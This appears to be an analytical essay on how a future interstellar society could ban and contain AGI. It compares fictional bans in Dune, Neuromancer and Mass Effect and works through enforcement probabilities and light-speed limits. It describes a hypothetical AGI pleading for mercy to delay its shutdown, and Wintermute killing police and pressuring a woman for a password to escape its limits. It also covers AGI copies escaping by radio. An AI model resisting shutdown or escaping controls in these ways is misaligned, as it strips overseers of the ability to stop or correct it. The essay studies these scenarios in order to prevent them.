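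A society that takes the objection seriously could stop the AGI and store it instead of deleting it. For the AGI, this might be more like a long anaesthetic than death. But it would also leave the kind of dormant copy that makes eradication impossible. The society could reduce the danger by encrypting the copy and dividing the key among seven colonies, so that decrypting it requires any five of the seven parts. If each colony independently has a 10% chance of losing control of its part in 300 years, the chance that a thief could collect five parts is about 1 in 5,700. The colonies could still lawfully restore the AGI, though exchanging the necessary messages would take decades.

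Storage also lets the moral decision wait until the emergency is over. An AGI that wanted to delay its shutdown could plead for mercy whether or not it felt anything, and inspectors with only minutes to act would have no way to tell. If the law required them to stop the machine first and preserve its memory, a court could consider the plea afterwards. The court would still have to decide how long it may keep an innocent mind switched off, and whether waking it in a computer with no outside contact would be any kinder.

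## Bans described in fiction, tested against the assumptions

Fiction writers often forbid AI because a clever machine would spoil the plot. As the blog TechnoLlama points out, if a starship's computer could instantly work out every possible outcome of a battle, the crew would have nothing to do. A fictional ban only has to keep AI out of the story, but the ban in *Assuming AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) is possible, how would it be prevented* has to work with today's physics and many competitors, only 300 years from now.

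The table shows how five well-known settings deal with the main problems of a ban.

| Setting | Electronic AGI | Biological AGI | Rivals who want AGI | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dune* | Religion forbids thinking machines | Mostly open | Taboo, death penalty and a transport monopoly | Near-instant travel |
| *Neuromancer* | Police register AIs and limit them | Open | One international police force | Only Earth and nearby space |
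| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Local physics prevents it | Open at human level | No agreement needed | Physics acts everywhere |
| *Revelation Space* | Ancient machines destroy advanced species | The same machines | The machines are stronger than nearly everyone | The machines are already spread across the galaxy |
| *Mass Effect* | Law, and a need for special hardware | A law with exceptions | A council of several species | Near-instant travel and messages |

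### *Dune*

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than 20,000 years from now. Over 10,000 years before the story, people rose up in the Butlerian Jihad and destroyed nearly all computers and robots. The resulting commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind" is still in force, and anyone who makes or owns such a machine faces death.

Destroying the computers closes the hardware route more thoroughly than any limit on chips. Mentats, people trained to do complex analysis in their heads, replace the computers. Under the poster's physics, Mentats could be good advisers but not supercomputers. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A million Mentats, each doing one operation per second, would need about 32 years to match one second of the chip's work.

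The ban does almost nothing to block the biological route to AGI. The Bene Tleilax, who trade in engineered life, grow copies of dead people and sell "twisted" Mentats. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, have spent thousands of years breeding people to produce a man with superhuman powers. Enforcing a ban that covered biological AGI would require inspecting both groups.

Belief alone would probably not hold the rivals to the ban for so long. For a 90% chance that 100 worlds all kept the taboo for 400 generations, each world could have at most a 1 in 380,000 chance of abandoning it per generation. But the Spacing Guild, whose navigators need a drug that comes from only one planet, also has a monopoly on interstellar travel, so it could strand any noble house that built thinking machines.

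The monopoly is the strongest part of the arrangement, but it fails the poster's test because it depends on faster-than-light ships and navigators who can see the future. Under today's physics, no drug would be essential to starflight, and some of the poster's many competing groups would build their own ships. Even in Herbert's later novels, the Tleilaxu learn to make the drug, and the Ixians, inventors who work at the edge of the law, build machines that can replace the navigators.

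The ban also causes great harm. TechnoLlama notes that it results in a brutal feudal society that treats many gifted people as property. In the prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, the war against the machines takes almost a century. People finally use nuclear weapons on every planet the machines control, killing millions of human slaves, but one hidden copy of the ruling AI survives.

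### *Neuromancer*

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), people may build AIs, but the AIs may not make themselves more intelligent. The Turing police register every AI and can wipe any that tries to do so. A rich family has avoided the rule by building a superintelligence as two separate AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, each of which is legal.

Wintermute wants to unite the halves but can't do it alone, so it recruits people, including a hacker called Case. When three Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them. The last safeguard is a password that a person has to speak at a terminal. Wintermute's team pressures the woman who knows it, and the two halves merge.

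The plot needs no faster-than-light travel or other new physics, so this is the most realistic of the five arrangements, but it fails completely. The police inspect AIs one at a time, so they miss the danger of combining two of them. A human password is useful, but it stops protecting anything if the person who knows it gives it away.

The Turing system licenses AGI rather than banning it, because Wintermute can already plan, persuade and deceive at least as well as a capable person. Licensing such AIs creates many chances for one to escape. If each of 100 star systems has ten registered AIs, and each AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of getting around its limits, the society should expect an average of one escape every ten years.

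The biological route is open too. Case works with a recording of a dead hacker's mind, which is stored in a portable memory module and keeps the hacker's skills. The police never have to work across long distances, because the action takes place on Earth and in nearby space, where messages take a second or so. In the poster's society, each star system would need its own police force.

### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

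Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones with different physics. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where human brains work but true AI and faster-than-light travel are impossible. Both are possible in the Beyond, which is farther from the galactic centre. Superintelligences live farther out still, in the Transcend. Nobody in the story knows whether the zones are natural.

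Inside the Slow Zone, the ban on electronic AGI is perfect, immediate, and needs no inspectors or treaties. But it contradicts the poster's assumption that technology can reproduce whatever makes a mind work. Brains and chips both depend on moving electric charges, and no known physics would disable every intelligent chip in a region while leaving the brains alone. The poster allows new discoveries, but atoms in distant stars emit the same patterns of light as atoms on Earth, which is strong evidence that the physics behind computer chips is the same there.

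The Slow Zone also leaves a biological route open, since an engineered brain should work wherever a natural one does. In the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the villains use a virus to turn people into obsessive specialists and connect them to machines to do work that computers there can't.

Nothing stops people from leaving the Slow Zone, either. Researchers from one human civilisation travel to the edge of the Transcend, open an ancient archive and wake a superintelligence called the Blight. It takes over several civilisations in the Beyond. The heroes stop it with a device that extends the Slow Zone by thousands of light-years, causing trillions of deaths.

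A society with the poster's physics could imitate the Slow Zone only by law, by making all its computers weak.

### *Revelation Space*

Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* series, which began in 2000, has little faster-than-light travel. Its Inhibitors are machines descended from a species that survived a galactic war about a billion years ago. They want to manage the collision between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, about 3 billion years from now. Until then, they destroy any species that passes a certain level of technology, because they think living species could never cooperate on a project that large.

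Extinction blocks both the hardware and biological routes to AGI, and it doesn't require rivals to agree. The Inhibitors also deal best with the problem of distance, because they spread across the galaxy long before humans existed.

The Inhibitors are far too indiscriminate for the poster's purpose. The poster's society has starships, so they would probably destroy it whether or not it built an AGI. They are also slow. People in the series live around other stars for centuries before the Inhibitors attack. In *The Prefect* (2007), set long before that attack, a copied human mind tries to seize a cluster of space habitats, the kind of breach an enforcer should have prevented.

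A writer could change the Inhibitors' trigger from starships to AGI. *How to avert AI. as a main player in the future?* considers a similar idea, in which a technologically superior species enforces a no-AI policy. An older enforcer is more plausible than it may sound. If two technological species appear at random times in the same billion years, the chance that they appear within 1,000 years of each other is about 1 in 500,000, so most alien neighbours would be either far ahead of humanity or far behind it.

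The poster, however, allows only "similar aliens". An enforcer much more advanced than everyone else would barely fit that condition, and if it were a machine as intelligent as the Inhibitors, it would be a guardian AGI. Even ancient enforcers can lose, as in Reynolds's fiction, where humans eventually get weapons from another alien species and drive the Inhibitors out of human space.

### *Mass Effect*

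In the *Mass Effect* games, which began in 2007, a council of several species governs a region called Citadel space. According to the in-game encyclopaedia, reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, AIs are "technically illegal" there. Virtual intelligences, which can hold a conversation but can't learn or act independently, are legal and common.

The law was a sensible response to a war between the quarians, one of the species, and the geth, networked machines the quarians had built. The quarians tried to exterminate the geth when the machines began to evolve. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the geth won, which led other species to suppress AI. A single geth has only simple instincts, but geth become more intelligent in groups, so inspectors who tested them one at a time would have found nothing illegal.

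Hardware makes the law easier to enforce. An AI needs a special quantum computer called a blue box and can't travel over a network. If someone loads its files into another blue box, the result is a new personality. Real physics partly supports this, because nobody can exactly copy an unknown quantum state. But developers wouldn't have to use a quantum computer. As far as most neuroscientists can tell, the human brain doesn't need to be one, and an AGI on ordinary chips could be copied perfectly.

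The biological controls are weaker. The council restricts genetic engineering, but medi-gel, an engineered substance that treats wounds, breaks the rules and remains in use because it is too useful to ban. A company that cured dementia with grown brain tissue could argue for the same exception.

Rivals repeatedly break the law on AI. Humanity runs a secret AI project in the novel *Mass Effect: Revelation* (2007), and in *Mass Effect 2* an extremist organisation installs an AI on the hero's ship. The geth live beyond the lawless Terminus Systems, where the council has no authority. To enforce the law over long distances, the council relies on mass relays, which move ships across the galaxy instantly, and on nearly instant messages, but neither is possible under the poster's physics.

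### What faster-than-light travel changes

Faster-than-light travel helps an enforcer arrive in time, but it also helps an AGI escape. The table is based on a breach 30 light-years from the enforcer and 4.25 light-years from the nearest other colony, an AGI that takes up one terabyte, and ordinary ships that fly at a tenth of light speed.

| Assumed technology | The enforcer arrives after | The AGI can reach the nearest colony after |
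|---|---|---|
| Nothing faster than light | 330 years | 4.25 years, by radio |
| Ships at 100 times light speed | 7 months | 16 days |
| Instant messages at 390 million bits per second | 300 years | Under 6 hours |
| Instant messages at 266 bits per second | 300 years | 4.25 years, by radio |
| Instant ships and fast, instant messages | Almost at once | Almost at once |

Fast ships help the enforcer most. If an AGI needs a year before it can leave or defend itself, and ships travel at 100 times light speed, one base can protect everything within 50 light-years, which is more than the whole society occupies. With ordinary ships, the same base could protect only a tenth of a light-year around it. But if the AGI can leave after a month, the base can protect only about four light-years around it, even with fast ships.

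Instant messages without fast ships are the worst combination, because a copy of the AGI could reach every colony with a suitable receiver on the day of its creation, while the enforcer would still be centuries away. The exception is an instant channel that carries very little data per second. At 266 bits per second, a 1,000-bit warning takes about four seconds to send, but a one-terabyte AGI takes about 950 years. Colonies could then switch off their radio receivers years before the AGI's radio transmission arrived. *Mass Effect* has a similar device that uses pairs of linked particles, although real particles of this kind can't carry messages.

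Enforcement depends on the routes ships take as well as their speed. Long-distance ships depend on the Guild in *Dune* and on relays in *Mass Effect*, so an enforcer could search them or refuse them passage. The council species in *Mass Effect* also leave a relay inactive until they know where it leads. If every ship had its own faster-than-light engine, there would be no such checkpoints.

Fast travel might also hold a central government together. Kevin Kohler's observation suggests that an empire can survive a message delay of at most three months. If so, Earth could govern a colony 30 light-years away only if messages traveled at least 120 times the speed of light.

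But people would also spread much farther. About 9,700 star systems lie within 100 light-years of the Sun, and ships at 100 times light speed could reach any of them in a year. Suppose people settled them all. To have a 90% chance of going 300 years without a breach, they would need to keep each system's yearly chance of one below about 1 in 28 million.

Under relativity, anyone who can send faster-than-light messages in every direction and from any moving ship can also send messages into the past. An enforcer could then receive news of a breach before it happened, but an AGI could also warn its earlier self about the enforcer. A writer who adds faster-than-light travel therefore needs a rule about messages to the past.

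### A setting that fits the assumptions

The least implausible setting under the original conditions has no faster-than-light travel or aliens, both of which the poster makes optional. It combines a simple taboo from *Dune*, local police from *Neuromancer* and an artificial Slow Zone from Vinge.

In this scenario, settlers start to leave the solar system 100 years from now, at a tenth of light speed. By the poster's date they live in the 20 nearest systems, all within about 13 light-years of the Sun. Before they left, an AI slightly less capable than an AGI caused a disaster that killed millions, so everyone grows up with the rule that no computer may exceed 10⁹ FLOP/s, about the speed of a home computer from 2000.

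Simple autopilots and search programs are still legal. The law also limits networks to stop people from combining many weak machines. (The commander in *Battlestar Galactica* goes further and bans networked computers aboard the ship.) A few jointly guarded supercomputers near the Sun handle the colonies' hardest design problems. To block the biological route, inspectors license brain scanners, visit fertility clinics and enforce a limit of 70 million connected neurons outside a body.

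Each system contains several competing states, which keep inspectors in one another's chip factories and laboratories. They all want the profits of AGI, but each is more afraid that a neighbour will get it first, so the competition that the poster assumes gives them a reason to enforce the ban. If inspectors find a secret project, the other states can sabotage it without waiting for help from Earth.

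The colonies quarantine any star system that builds an AGI. If defenders have the advantage, this gives the rest of the society a good chance of surviving a breach of the ban.

The small number of colonies also makes prevention easier. By the poster's date, the 20 colonies have about 2,050 years of history between them, and the solar system adds another 300. For a 90% chance of no breach, the yearly chance of a breach in each system must average less than about 1 in 22,000. That limit is still demanding, especially near the Sun, where most of the industry is. If the yearly chance there were 1 in 5,000, the solar system alone would account for more than half of the permitted risk.

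The weakest point is the limit on computers. Faster machines would help almost every business, including those with no interest in AGI, and each exception would sound as reasonable as the one for medi-gel. Rival inspectors are good at catching a state that breaks the limit, but they can't help if all the states in a system agree to relax it. If the states raised the limit tenfold every 25 years, first for hospitals, then for weather forecasts, then for asteroid mining, one legal computer would be about as fast as a human brain after 150 years.
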